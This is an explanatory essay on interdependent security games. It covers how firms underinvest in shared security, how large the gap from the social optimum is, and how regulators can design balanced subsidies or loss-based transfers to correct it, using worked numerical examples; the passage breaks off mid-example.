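# Using monetary transfers to bring about socially optimal security investment in interdependent security games

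## The security game, the regulator and the transfer

An interdependent security game models several organisations that each choose how much to spend on protection, when the risk to each also depends on what the others spend. Examples include firms that share a computer network and airlines that pass baggage to one another. A firm pays the full cost of its security, but part of the benefit goes to its neighbours, so firms left to themselves tend to buy less than would be best for the group. A regulator can try to correct this by charging some firms and paying others according to how much security they buy. Choosing those amounts is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and works back to rules that would produce it.

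Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, named the problem and analyzed it for airlines deciding whether to screen their passengers' checked bags. Screening removes the danger from those bags, but the airline still loads bags transferred from other airlines, and at the time every airline except El Al did so without inspecting them again. Kunreuther and Heal point to Pan Am flight 103, which a bomb destroyed over Lockerbie in December 1988. The bag containing the bomb started in Malta and reached the flight in London by way of Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it in Frankfurt or London.

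Suppose there are two airlines, and an explosion costs an airline L. An airline that does not screen has a probability p of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane, and a probability q of passing one on to its partner. If the partner screens, screening reduces an airline's expected loss by pL. If the partner does not, screening reduces it by only pL(1 − q), because there is a chance q that the partner's bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. Screening is therefore less worthwhile for an airline when its partner does not screen, and for some screening costs the game has two equilibria, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does.

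In a computer network, a virus on one machine can damage every other machine, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. Kunreuther and Heal let the number of unprotected neighbours grow without limit and assume that contagion is certain (q = 1). The expected loss that the others inflict on a protected airline then approaches 63 percent of L, while on a protected computer it approaches L.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) approaches the subject from computing, using teams of programmers and system administrators whose combined effort determines whether a system works. In *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (2013), Naghizadeh and Liu trace this family of games to Varian's paper and Kunreuther and Heal's. They let firms buy any amount of security, whereas Kunreuther and Heal let firms choose only whether to invest. Naghizadeh and Liu's model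 also puts few restrictions on how one firm's risk depends on another's spending.

### What a firm chooses and what it pays

There are N firms. Firm i chooses its investment x_i, an amount of security that can be zero or any positive number, and pays c_i per unit. The investment profile x lists all the firms' choices. In *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games*, Laszka, Felegyhazi and Buttyan distinguish yes-or-no decisions, such as buying an antivirus product, from decisions of degree, such as setting the sensitivity of an intrusion detector. A more sensitive detector raises more alarms, and experts must spend time on each. The constant unit cost is a simplification, and some later models make each further unit more expensive than the last.

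The risk function f_i(x) is firm i's expected monetary loss from attacks, given what every firm has invested in security. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that it falls when any firm, including firm i, invests more. They also assume that it is strictly convex, so the first units of security reduce risk more than later ones, because basic measures stop many attacks but no measure stops them all.

The first of these assumptions can fail. Most of these games treat the attacker as a fixed background threat. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, also consider an attacker who sees how well each firm has protected itself and picks a target accordingly, so a firm that invests more diverts the attack towards others. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, conjectures that private defence against such an attacker is largely a contest over who gets hit, but does not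 derive this from a game with many defenders. Laszka and colleagues add that diversion is hard to observe because analysts seldom know attackers' motives. Where diversion outweighs the protection that spills over to other firms, a subsidy would push investment in the wrong direction. The rest of the theory applies where the spillover is larger.

The last piece is the transfer t_i, the money that firm i pays to the regulator. A negative t_i is a payment from the regulator to the firm. The transfer can depend on the firm's own investment and on everyone else's. Firm i then tries to make this sum as small as it can:

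total cost of firm i = f_i(x) + c_i x_i + t_i

Money enters this sum linearly, so a dollar of transfer counts the same as a dollar of expected loss, whether the firm is rich or poor. A firm with a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a million dollars treats that risk as equivalent to a certain loss of ten thousand dollars. A fixed charge that the firm cannot alter by its own choices makes it poorer but does not change its investment, so the regulator can move money between firms without affecting their behaviour. These are strong assumptions, and they do not fit a firm that is near bankruptcy or one that would pay extra to avoid a rare disaster.

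### Patterns of dependence

The risk function has to describe how one firm's spending protects another. Three patterns recur, and Varian illustrates two of them with the walls of a city:

- Total effort: every firm's risk depends on the sum x_1 + ... + x_N, as when a wall's strength depends on the combined work of all its builders.
- Weakest link: every firm's risk depends on the smallest investment, as when attackers climb a wall at its lowest point.
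- Weighted total effort: firm i's risk depends on a_i1 x_1 + ... + a_iN x_N, where the weight a_ij measures how far a unit bought by firm j protects firm i, as when a software supplier's security matters a great deal to its customers and theirs matters little to it.

Varian also considers a best-shot case, in which only the largest investment counts, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

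The weakest-link case does not fully satisfy the assumptions above. If one firm invests less than the others, extra investment by any other firm changes nobody's risk, so risk does not strictly fall with each firm's investment. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, therefore require only that risk never rises when a firm invests more.

Weighted total effort is the most flexible of the three, and recent work builds on it. *BRAID* (Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a game by a list of unit costs and a table of weights, with each firm's weight on its own investment set to 1. One variant adds a parameter for how well one firm's effort can substitute for another's. At the top of the parameter's range, the variant reduces to the plain weighted sum. As the parameter falls, a neighbour's protection becomes a poorer substitute for a firm's own.

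Take three firms on a shared network. Each expects to lose 40,000 dollars a year to attacks if nobody buys any security. A unit of security costs firms 1 and 2 10,000 dollars a year and costs firm 3 12,000, perhaps because its systems are older. Every unit counts in full towards the buyer's own protection and half as much towards each of the other two. In thousands of dollars, firm 1's risk function is

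f_1(x) = 40 · exp(−(x_1 + 0.5 x_2 + 0.5 x_3))

and the other two have the same form, with the full weight on their own investment. If each firm buys one unit, each has a protection level of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 and an expected loss of 40 · exp(−2), or about 5,400 dollars. Before any transfer, firms 1 and 2 then bear a total cost of about 15,400 each and firm 3 about 17,400.

### Equilibrium, optimum and externality

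A Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. In the security game, this means that each firm's investment minimizes its total cost, including the transfer, given the other firms' investments. In the textbook account, which Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022) present for engineers in *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*, the players know one another's options and payoffs. Real firms do not know one another's costs so well, so Naghizadeh and Liu interpret the equilibrium as the end point of a process in which each firm repeatedly observes the others and adjusts its investment until no firm can gain from a further change on its own.

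The social cost of a profile x is the sum of expected losses and investment costs, f_i(x) + c_i x_i, over all firms. The social optimum, x*, is the profile with the lowest social cost. The sum excludes transfers because they only redistribute money. If the social cost is strictly convex, the optimum is unique. This holds in the three-firm example because the sum of the three risk functions is strictly convex and the investment costs are linear.

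"Social" here covers only the firms in the game. Kunreuther and Heal mention the collapse of a building, which can cause economic disruption well beyond the owner's loss. A regulator who cares about people outside the game would have to add their losses to the sum.

The equilibrium and the optimum differ because of the externality, the effect of one firm's investment on the expected losses of the others. Suppose none of the three firms has bought anything and firm 1 buys one unit for 10,000 dollars. Its own expected loss drops from 40,000 to about 14,700, a saving of 25,300. The expected losses of firms 2 and 3 each drop to about 24,300, so the two firms together save about 31,500. More than half of the benefit goes to firms that paid nothing for it, and firm 1 has no reason to count savings to the other firms when it decides whether to buy a second unit.

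A transfer can make a firm take into account the benefit its investment brings to others. If firm 1 receives more, or pays less, whenever its investment helps the other firms, their savings enter its own total cost. Economists call this internalising the externality. Implementing the social optimum means designing rules under which x* is an equilibrium of the game. Naghizadeh and Liu adopt the stricter goal that every equilibrium should be x*. A regulator sets the rules but cannot choose among the equilibria they allow, so if the rules also allow a bad equilibrium, the good one is not guaranteed.

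### What a good scheme must do

A scheme should first lead firms to invest optimally, and second balance its budget. The budget is exactly balanced when the transfers sum to zero, so that charges on some firms pay for rewards to others. It is weakly balanced when they sum to zero or more, so that the regulator may keep a surplus but never pays in. A scheme whose transfers sum to less than zero needs outside money every year, usually from taxpayers.

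The third requirement is that firms take part willingly, and here security differs from most goods. A good is public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates the second property, non-excludability, with a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. Security is similar, because when the members of a scheme clean up their machines, a firm that refused to join also receives fewer attacks from them without paying anything.

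Naghizadeh and Liu, in the 2015 paper, contrast this with a communication system in which an operator allots transmission power. A user who stays out of that scheme gets no power, so the operator can demand a lot from those who join. A security regulator has no such threat. Many schemes need only show that each participant does better than it did before the scheme existed. Voluntary participation in a security scheme is a harder test, because it requires that no firm do better by leaving while the others stay in. A firm can easily pass the first test and fail the second, since a firm that leaves still benefits from much of the protection that the others continue to buy. How much it benefits depends on the exit equilibrium, the outcome of the game between the leaver and the firms that remain.

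A government can avoid the third requirement by making the scheme compulsory, or by making membership a condition of doing business with it. Naghizadeh and Liu's 2013 scheme relies on such an arrangement. The regulator could also be a trade association. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could insist on baggage checks, with its members refusing baggage transfers from any airline that did not comply. An association that firms can quit has more reason than a ministry to worry about participation.

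### What the regulator knows and sees

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, airlines have perfect information about risks and costs, and a regulator with the same information can calculate the best outcome directly. Naghizadeh and Liu instead treat c_i and the form of f_i as private information that firm i knows and the regulator does not, which is closer to practice. Laszka and colleagues observe that firms under-report security incidents, for commercial reasons and to protect privacy, so outsiders have little data for estimating any firm's risk. If the regulator asks the firms directly, a firm whose transfer depends on its answer has a motive to misreport.

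Chremos and Malikopoulos borrow an example from the economist Eric Maskin to show that rules can sometimes work despite this kind of ignorance. A parent wants to divide a cake between two children so that each thinks their own piece is at least half, but does not know how either child values the cake. Letting one child cut and the other choose solves the problem, even though the parent never learns what the children think of the pieces.

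A regulator may lack information about firms' costs and risks, about their investments, or about both. A transfer that depends on x_i requires someone to measure x_i, and a regulator could know every firm's costs exactly and still be unable to verify that a firm has made the investment it reports. The easiest case to analyse is one in which the regulator knows every c_i and f_i and observes every x_i, so it can calculate x*.

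## Finding the social optimum and the size of the gap

A regulator who knows all the costs and risks can calculate both the socially optimal investments and the investments that firms will choose on their own. The difference in social cost between the two is the most that transfers can save.

Without a transfer, a firm compares the price of a little more security with the drop in its own expected loss, and keeps buying until the two are equal. If even the first purchase saves less than it costs, the firm buys nothing. So at a Nash equilibrium every firm that invests satisfies

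−∂f_i/∂x_i = c_i

The left side is firm i's marginal loss reduction, the rate at which its own expected loss falls as it buys more. At the social optimum, the savings to every firm count:

−(∂f_1/∂x_i + ∂f_2/∂x_i + ... + ∂f_N/∂x_i) = c_i

### Three identical firms

Take three firms that each expect to lose 1 million dollars a year if nobody buys security. A unit costs each of them 200,000 dollars a year and protects its buyer twice as much as it protects either of the others:

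f_i(x) = 1,000,000 · exp(−2x_i − the sum of the others' x_j)

With this function, an extra unit of investment by firm i reduces its own expected loss at the rate 2f_i. Each firm buys security until this rate equals the unit price of 200,000 dollars, so its expected loss is 100,000 dollars. Since all three firms buy the same amount x, the loss is 1,000,000 · exp(−4x), and x is ln(10)/4, or about 0.576 units. Each firm spends 115,129 dollars on security, which brings its total cost, including the expected loss, to 215,129 dollars.

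The social optimum also takes into account how each firm's investment benefits its two neighbours, whose losses fall at the rates f_j and f_k. Together with the firm's own rate, these sum to 4f, so investment should continue until each firm's expected loss is 50,000 dollars. That takes ln(20)/4, or 0.749, units per firm and lowers the total cost per firm to 199,787 dollars. Each firm spends 34,657 dollars more on security than at the equilibrium and expects to lose 50,000 dollars less.

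The firms do not reach the social optimum on their own. If two of them each buy the optimal 0.749 units, the third minimizes its total cost by buying only 0.402 units. Its total cost is then 180,472 dollars, about 19,300 less than if it had also bought 0.749 units. A subsidy of 100,000 dollars per unit would remove this incentive to buy less.

A well-known rule for a single firm's security spending is misleading here. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) builds on Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model, in which a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on security. In the example, a firm that bought no security while the others stayed at the equilibrium would expect to lose 316,228 dollars. A firm's equilibrium spending of 115,129 dollars is 36 percent of that loss, which is within the limit. At the optimum,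 the same calculation gives 67 percent. Applying the rule firm by firm would therefore make the optimum look wasteful, although the three firms together spend only 15 percent of the 3 million dollars they would lose without any security.

### Firms that differ

Identical firms all buy more security at the social optimum than at the equilibrium, but when firms have different costs, some may not. In the earlier example, three smaller firms each face a loss of $40,000, and a unit of security costs $10,000 for firms 1 and 2 and $12,000 for firm 3.

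| | Units at equilibrium | Units at optimum | Total cost at equilibrium (dollars) | Total cost at optimum (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 or 2 | 0.784 | 1.498 | 17,843 | 18,979 |
| Firm 3 | 0.420 | 0.112 | 17,036 | 9,339 |
| All three | 1.988 | 3.107 | 52,722 | 47,296 |

Moving to the social optimum nearly doubles investment by the two firms with low security costs and cuts the high-cost firm's investment by almost three quarters. Requiring every firm to spend more would therefore not achieve it. Firm 3 saves about $7,700 at the optimum, but firms 1 and 2 are each about $1,100 worse off, so they have no reason to agree to it without compensation.

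Naghizadeh and Liu work through an extreme case, a total effort game in which firms have unequal unit costs. Only the firm with the lowest cost invests, both at the equilibrium and at the optimum, and the others free-ride. At the optimum, that firm invests until its own marginal loss reduction falls to its unit cost divided by N.

A firm's socially optimal investment depends on its position in the network as well as its cost. In the model of *Protecting shared information in networks* (2019), attacks strike at random, and the optimal investments depend on the network but the equilibrium investments do not. On a ring of n firms, for example, each firm invests 1/n in equilibrium. A regulator therefore cannot even approximate the optimum by scaling up every firm's current spending by the same factor.

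### The price of anarchy

The usual measure of the gap is the price of anarchy, the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the social cost of the optimum. A value of 1 means that firms left alone do as well as possible. For the three identical firms the ratio is 645,388 / 599,360, or 1.077, and for the three smaller firms it is 1.115.

*How Bad Are Selfish Investments in Network Security?* (Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand, 2011) gives upper bounds on this ratio. The price of anarchy is at most the largest amount that the whole group would save, starting from the equilibrium, if any one firm spent another dollar on security. Because risk functions are convex, the savings per dollar on the way to the optimum cannot exceed this initial rate. In the example with identical firms, an extra dollar at the equilibrium saves its buyer one dollar and each of its two neighbours fifty cents, so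 the bound is 2.

With weighted total effort and equal unit costs, the bound is therefore one plus the ratio of the protection that a firm's unit of investment gives all the other firms to the protection it gives the firm itself. Jiang and colleagues also model firms that send one another harmful traffic. In that model, the bound depends on how unevenly firms damage one another, and it is high when one firm does much more damage to another than it suffers in return.

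The true ratio can be far below the bound, as it is here (1.077 against 2). It comes close to the bound when expected losses fall towards zero in nearly a straight line as investment rises. Over a long range of investment, each extra dollar then saves the group almost as many dollars as the bound, but saves the firm spending it just under one dollar, so the firm doesn't invest. With the exponential function in the example, the savings from each extra dollar shrink quickly, and the firms stop much nearer the optimum.

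A larger potential loss does not widen the gap in this example. If each firm stood to lose 10 million dollars a year, firms left alone would still invest until the expected loss was 100,000 dollars, and the optimum would still bring it to 50,000. The gap would stay at 15,343 dollars per firm, and the price of anarchy would fall to 1.049. The gap does widen with more neighbours. With the same weights and costs, the price of anarchy is 1.56 for ten firms and 2.26 for twenty.

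Much larger ratios appear in models of contagion. *Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion* (2025) studies large populations choosing precautions against a biological or digital virus. It finds that the price of anarchy grows exponentially with the reproduction number, which is how many others one infected member infects at the start. On attack graphs, which map an intruder's possible routes, defenders who misjudge probabilities can add to the loss. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, points to another cause. When investment by some agents makes others more willing to invest, as among Kunreuther and Heal's airlines, a network can get stuck at an equilibrium with little security, and the price of anarchy is calculated from the worst equilibrium.

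*A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) includes a case where each agent chooses whether to pay c for complete protection. If some agents pay and others do not in equilibrium, both options must cost the same, so everyone bears a cost of c. The price of anarchy is then c divided by the lowest average cost the population could reach by choosing how many members to protect.

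### The tax implied by a large network

With thousands of firms, nobody can write down every risk function. La (2017), in *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security*, groups firms by their number of neighbours, d, and assumes that each is too small to affect the whole. A firm faces direct attacks at rate τ and, from each neighbour, an average of e indirect attacks that spread from firms already infected. If it invests a dollars, each attack succeeds with probability p(a) and costs L. Its total cost is

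(τ + d·e) · L · p(a) + a

The exposure e rises with ρ, the chance that an attack on a randomly chosen neighbour succeeds. La alters the game by replacing e with e + ρ·(de/dρ), so that firms act as if neighbours were more dangerous than they are. Every profile that locally minimises social cost is an equilibrium of the altered game. If the new term always rises with ρ, the altered game has exactly one equilibrium, which is the social optimum. The proof does not need social cost to be convex, and contagion often makes it non-convex.

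The added term is the tax. If e is proportional to ρ raised to a power b, the tax is b times the firm's expected losses from indirect attacks. If those losses are 30,000 dollars a year and b is 2, the firm pays 60,000 dollars a year. The tax can be based on the firm's own losses because they are proportional to the harm it does to others. The same weakness that lets an infection in also lets it out, and every link runs both ways, so a firm that is easy to infect and has many neighbours suffers more and passes on more in the same proportion. Investing more reduces both the firm's indirect losses and its tax.

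In La's simulations, the price of anarchy rose as b increased from 1.1 to 2 and as networks became denser. The regulator needs to estimate b, which requires knowing how sharply attacks multiply as firms become more vulnerable. La does not claim that the model's quantities would hold in practice. The condition for a single equilibrium can also fail if exposure levels off as neighbours weaken.

### Computing the two profiles

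When the social cost is convex, standard optimisation software finds the optimum quickly even with many firms. *Optimal Cybersecurity Investments in Large Networks Using SIS Model* (Mai, La and Battou, 2020) studies a network whose parts can be infected, recover and be infected again. Minimising the network's average cost over time is not a convex problem, so a search can stop at an investment profile that is better than similar profiles but not the best overall. The paper replaces the problem with a convex approximation and gives a condition under which both have the same solution.

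Botteghi, Centonze and colleagues (2026), in *Network Security under Heterogeneous Cyber-Risk Profiles and Contagion*, model a single defender who spreads protection over a network before an attacker picks targets. When the attacker is penalized for concentrating on a few targets, the best allocation follows from counting the pairs of nodes that would be cut off from each other if a given node, or two given nodes together, were immune. The counts are weighted by how much the defender and the attacker value the nodes. A node on the only route between two valuable regions therefore deserves protection even if its own contents are worth little.

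The equilibrium has to be computed separately, and simultaneous updating can fail to reach it even in the three-firm example. If all three identical firms start at zero and respond to each other at the same moment, each buys 1.151 units. Each is then so well protected by its neighbours that its best response is to buy nothing, so all three drop to zero and the cycle repeats forever. Damping solves this by moving each firm only part of the way to its best response at every step. No known method computes an equilibrium quickly for all games.

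Nowrouzi and colleagues trained a neural network on games they had already solved by damped steps, so that it predicts the equilibrium directly. It is up to 43 times faster than damped steps, on networks of up to 200 firms, with errors below 0.5 percent where neighbours' protection adds up and below 2 percent where it is a poorer substitute for a firm's own. It is less reliable at predicting how investment shifts when a parameter changes, with errors of 2 to 7 percent for changes in cost and usually 11 to 17 percent for changes in the strength of a link. The neural network does not predict the social optimum, but a regulator could use it to try out many subsidies, since each subsidy only changes the firms' costs.

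### When the gap is too small, and when the target is wrong

A transfer scheme is worthwhile only if it saves more than it costs to run. With three identical firms, the most it can save is 46,028 dollars a year, or 15,343 per firm. If checking each firm's security costs 20,000 dollars a year, the regulator should not intervene. The saving shrinks quickly as firms become less connected. If each unit of security protected a neighbour one fifth as much as it does in the example, the saving would be about 1,500 dollars per firm, a tenth as much. There would be no saving if each firm expected to lose less than 50,000 dollars without security, because the optimum would then be to buy none.

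In some models, the gap is small even in large networks. In *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (2025), agents choose their own links and can pay for immunity, and the networks they form achieve close to the maximum possible welfare as the number of agents grows. Unlike firms on a fixed network, these agents can limit their risk by choosing their connections.

A regulator also has to estimate the risk functions, and a wrong estimate leads it to set the wrong target. The table shows what happens to the three identical firms if they all meet that target. Doing nothing costs 215,129 dollars per firm.

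| The regulator's estimate | Target (units per firm) | Actual cost per firm (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.749 | 199,787 |
| Losses 10 percent too low | 0.723 | 200,074 |
| Losses twice their true size | 0.922 | 209,444 |
| Losses half their true size | 0.576 | 215,129 |
| Protection of neighbours half its true strength | 0.903 | 207,569 |
| Protection of neighbours twice its true strength | 0.567 | 216,947 |

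Small errors in the regulator's estimates raise social cost very little, because it is nearly flat around the optimum. Estimating losses at half their true value removes the whole benefit, because the target then equals what the firms buy on their own. A regulator that overestimates spillovers assumes that firms already protect one another well, and asks for less security than they would buy on their own.

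Misjudging how firms fail can be worse, because it can give the correction the wrong sign. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* finds that banks spend too little on cybersecurity when an attack would make them fail by running out of cash, since they ignore the damage to payments and lending. When an attack would instead make them insolvent, they spend too much on preventing attacks and too little on the financial reserves they would need to survive one. A subsidy for security would help in the first case but make the second worse.

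## Setting a balanced transfer when costs and risks are known

A regulator that knows the social optimum could order each firm to invest its socially optimal amount. A transfer leads to the same investments by changing the price of security, so that each firm picks that amount when it minimizes its own total cost. To set the price, the regulator has to work out how much a unit of security bought by one firm is worth to the others.

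### The subsidy per unit

At the social optimum, the last unit that a firm buys saves the buyer less than it costs, and the shortfall equals what the other firms save. A payment that covers this shortfall is called a Pigouvian subsidy, after the economist Arthur Pigou. For firm i, the rate per unit is

s_i = −(the sum of ∂f_j/∂x_i over all other firms j), calculated at x*

In the example with three identical firms, each expects to lose 50,000 dollars at the optimum. Additional security at firm 1 reduces the expected losses of firms 2 and 3 at a rate of 50,000 dollars each per unit, so the subsidy is 100,000 dollars per unit, half the unit's price.

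To check that x* is now an equilibrium, suppose that every other firm invests its optimal amount. Firm i then chooses x_i to minimize

f_i(x_i, the others at x*) + c_i x_i − s_i x_i

This function is strictly convex in x_i because f_i is strictly convex and the other two terms are linear, so a point where its slope is zero is its only minimum. The slope at x_i* is ∂f_i/∂x_i + c_i − s_i. Substituting the definition of s_i gives c_i minus the marginal savings of all the firms together, which is zero at the optimum when x_i* is positive, so firm i can do no better than x_i*. If the optimum has firm i investing nothing, the slope at zero investment is zero or positive, so the firm has no reason to invest. The same argument applies to every firm.

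In the example, a firm that pays 100,000 dollars per unit after the subsidy buys the optimal 0.749 units if the other two firms do the same.

The regulator has to fix the rate in advance. If it recalculated the rate from the firms' current losses, a firm that bought more security would make its neighbours safer, which would lower the rate on all the units it had already bought. In the example, this would cut the reward for one more unit at the optimum from 100,000 dollars to about 25,000 dollars.

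Setting the wrong rate, like setting the wrong target, loses part of the possible saving. A subsidy of 50,000 dollars per unit, which is 50,000 too low, achieves 69 percent of the saving, while one of 150,000, which is 50,000 too high, achieves 37 percent.

### Dividing the bill

At the optimum, each firm in the example receives 74,893 dollars, and the three together receive 224,680. The regulator can raise this money from the same firms by splitting each firm's subsidy equally among the others:

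t_i = −s_i x_i + (1/(N − 1)) · (the sum of s_j x_j over all other firms j)

The transfers sum to zero whatever the firms invest. The subsidy to firm j, s_j x_j, enters firm j's transfer with a minus sign, and each of the N − 1 other firms pays 1/(N − 1) of it, so together they pay the whole subsidy.

The charge in firm i's transfer depends only on the other firms' investments. Firm i cannot change it by investing more or less, so it still receives the full subsidy of s_i per unit, and x* remains an equilibrium.

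When all three identical firms buy 0.749 units, each receives a subsidy of 74,893 dollars and pays a charge of the same amount, so the net transfer is zero. If firm 1 cuts its purchase to 0.402 units, the amount it would prefer without a transfer, its subsidy falls to 40,236 dollars but its charge stays the same. It then pays a net 34,657 dollars, split equally between firms 2 and 3. Firm 1's total cost rises from 199,787 to 215,129 dollars, whereas without the transfer the cut would have saved it about 19,300 dollars.

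Dividing the whole bill equally among all the firms, including the one that receives the subsidy, weakens the incentive because each firm pays back 1/N of its own subsidy. With three firms, a subsidy of 100,000 dollars per unit is worth only 66,667 dollars, so each firm invests 0.677 units and the scheme achieves 85 percent of the possible saving. The incentive falls by half with two firms and by a twentieth with twenty.

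The regulator can correct for this by raising the rate to N/(N − 1) times s_i, which is 150,000 dollars in the example. This makes the result identical to the formula above. With equal rates, both versions pay a firm for each unit above the average and charge it for each unit below. Falkinger (1996), in *Efficient private provision of public goods by rewarding deviations from average*, proposed this rule for public goods in general. It works even if contributors understand that their own subsidies add to the bill they pay.

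### Who gains from the balanced scheme

When firms differ, how the regulator divides the bill determines which firms gain. In the example with three smaller firms, the subsidy is 6,000 dollars per unit for firms 1 and 2, which make most of the investment at the optimum, and 4,000 for firm 3. The table compares three balanced schemes that all lead to the same investments.

| Division of the bill | Firm 1 or 2 pays (dollars) | Firm 3 pays (dollars) | Total cost of firm 1 or 2 (dollars) | Total cost of firm 3 (dollars) |
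|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 0 | 17,843 | 17,036 |
| Equal shares among the other firms | −4,270 | 8,541 | 14,708 | 17,880 |
| Shares in proportion to benefit | −5,768 | 11,537 | 13,210 | 20,876 |
| Equal shares, plus 1,500 dollars from each of firms 1 and 2 to firm 3 | −2,770 | 5,541 | 16,208 | 14,880 |

With equal shares, firm 3 is 844 dollars worse off than if the regulator had done nothing, although the group saves 5,426 dollars. Charging each firm for the benefit it gets from the others makes firm 3 much worse off still, because it relies most on its neighbours' protection, even though this rule seems fairer. Naghizadeh and Liu show that their externality mechanism produces these benefit-based payments in equilibrium.

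The last row adds a fixed payment to the equal shares. This leaves investment unchanged and affects only who gains, and here all three firms end up better off than they started. To choose the size of the payment, the regulator has to know what each firm would have paid without the scheme. It also has to keep the amount fixed, because if firm 3 expected a bad result this year to bring a larger payment next year, it would have a reason to produce one.

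### Charging firms for one another's losses

A different transfer charges each firm the expected losses of all the others:

t_i = the sum of f_j(x) over all other firms j

Firm i's total cost is then the sum of all firms' expected losses plus its own investment cost. This equals the social cost minus the other firms' spending on security, which firm i cannot change. The investment that minimizes firm i's total cost therefore also minimizes the social cost, given what the others invest.

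The regulator needs less information to set this loss-based charge than to set the subsidy. It does not have to calculate x*. It also does not have to know any firm's unit cost, because each firm weighs its own cost when it decides how much security to buy. It does have to know the expected losses at whatever profile the firms choose, or else collect the charges after real incidents.

The drawback is that the scheme collects a lot of money. In the example with identical firms, each firm pays 100,000 dollars at the optimum, and the regulator takes in 300,000. Each firm's total cost is 299,787 dollars, compared with 215,129 without the scheme.

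Giving the money to the firms that suffer the losses would remove their own incentive to invest. Varian shows this with two parties whose combined effort protects a system. A fine for failure, equal to the other party's loss, leads the party with the lower cost of effort to make the optimal effort. If the fine goes to the other party as compensation, that party no longer loses from a failure and makes no effort. This does no harm in Varian's case because the optimum requires effort only from the party with the lower cost.

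Compensating firms in proportion to their expected losses does harm in the three-firm example, where all the firms should invest. Suppose the regulator pays each firm twice its expected loss, which returns all the money that the charges bring in. If a firm at the optimum buys slightly less security, its own expected loss and its charges together rise at a rate of 200,000 dollars per unit, but its compensation rises at the same rate. The firm therefore gains the 200,000 dollars per unit that it saves on security.

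A rebate preserves the incentive only if it does not depend on the investment of the firm receiving it. In the example, no set of rebates can meet this condition and balance the budget at every investment profile. The rebates would have to add up to 2(f_1 + f_2 + f_3) whatever the firms invest. If we differentiate both sides with respect to x_1, x_2 and x_3 in turn, the sum of the rebates becomes zero, because each rebate leaves out one of these investments. The right side becomes −4(f_1 + f_2 + f_3), which is never zero, so the two sides cannot be equal everywhere.

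An exception arises when some firm cannot affect another's losses. Take four firms in a ring, each exposed only to its two neighbours. The regulator can charge firms 2 and 4 for firm 1's expected losses and pay the money to firm 3, which cannot affect those losses. If it does the same for every firm, the budget balances at every investment profile and no firm's incentives change.

The conflict is an instance of a wider problem. Anderlini and Siconolfi (1999), in *Efficient Provision of Public Goods with Endogenous Redistribution*, recount a 1980 result by the economists Laffont and Maskin. If a scheme makes each participant's best choice independent of what the others do, it cannot both provide public goods efficiently and balance its budget in and out of equilibrium. The balanced subsidy avoids this problem because it lets a firm's best choice depend on what the other firms do. That choice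 is x_i* if the others choose x*, but it may be different if they do not.

### Why regulators want a balanced budget

Taxes usually pay for an unbalanced subsidy, and they discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. Economists call this the cost of public funds. With three identical firms, the subsidy costs 224,680 dollars a year and reduces the social cost by 46,028 dollars. The unbalanced subsidy therefore does more harm than good if raising each tax dollar costs the economy more than about 20 cents beyond that dollar.

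The regulator could reduce the subsidy to 51,986 dollars by paying only for units above the 0.576 that each firm buys anyway. The scheme would then be worthwhile unless the extra cost per tax dollar exceeded about 89 cents. But if firms learned beforehand that the regulator would use their current spending as the baseline, they would gain by spending less until the baseline was set.

*Subsidy design for better social outcomes* (2024) uses a stricter test for games in which several agents maintain parts of a shared system. It adds the whole subsidy to the social cost of the worst equilibrium and divides the sum by the social cost of the optimum. The unbalanced subsidy in the example has a ratio of 1.37, which is worse than the 1.077 from leaving the firms alone. The test suits an agency with a limited budget, but it overstates the loss to society, because the firms receive the money and only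 the cost of raising it is lost.

Weak balance is often enough for a government because a surplus doesn't burden taxpayers. The firms, however, lose every dollar that leaves the group. A trade association that collected $300,000 in charges could hardly present the result as a saving for its members. Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues point out in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms* that in many settings there is no natural party to absorb a surplus or cover a deficit.

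The regulator can easily balance the transfers at the optimum alone. In the loss-based scheme, it can return a fixed 100,000 dollars to each firm, which exactly offsets the charges when every firm buys 0.749 units. But if firm 1 buys a full unit, losses fall and the regulator collects about 84,000 dollars less than it returns. If firm 1 buys only 0.402 units, the regulator has 182,843 dollars left over.

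Whoever keeps that surplus benefits if firm 1 underinvests. Under this scheme, firm 1 loses only 22,106 dollars by buying 0.402 units instead of 0.749. An outside operator could secretly pay it 50,000 dollars to do so, and both would gain, while firms 2 and 3 would each lose about 91,000 dollars. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations* describes this objection, which Eswaran and Kotwal raised against schemes where an outsider collects money when a group performs badly. If the firms expect such a bribe, the optimum is no longer an equilibrium.

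Firms also take time to reach an equilibrium. Naghizadeh and Liu want the budget to balance away from equilibrium because their firms reach it through repeated rounds of messages, and a shortfall before then would complicate the process. In a real scheme, firms might spend the first years away from equilibrium while they adjust their budgets and replace old systems. With the balanced subsidy, the regulator needs no reserve for those years.

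### When a subsidy leaves several equilibria

A transfer that makes x* an equilibrium may also allow other equilibria. For the three identical firms, x* is the only equilibrium under the subsidy. Each firm's own investment protects it twice as much as a neighbour's does, which rules out equilibria in which the firms invest different amounts.

Lopsided outcomes can survive when firms depend more on each other than on themselves. Suppose two firms store each other's backups, so that a unit of security protects the other firm twice as much as it protects the buyer:

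f_1(x) = 1,000,000 · exp(−x_1 − 2x_2)

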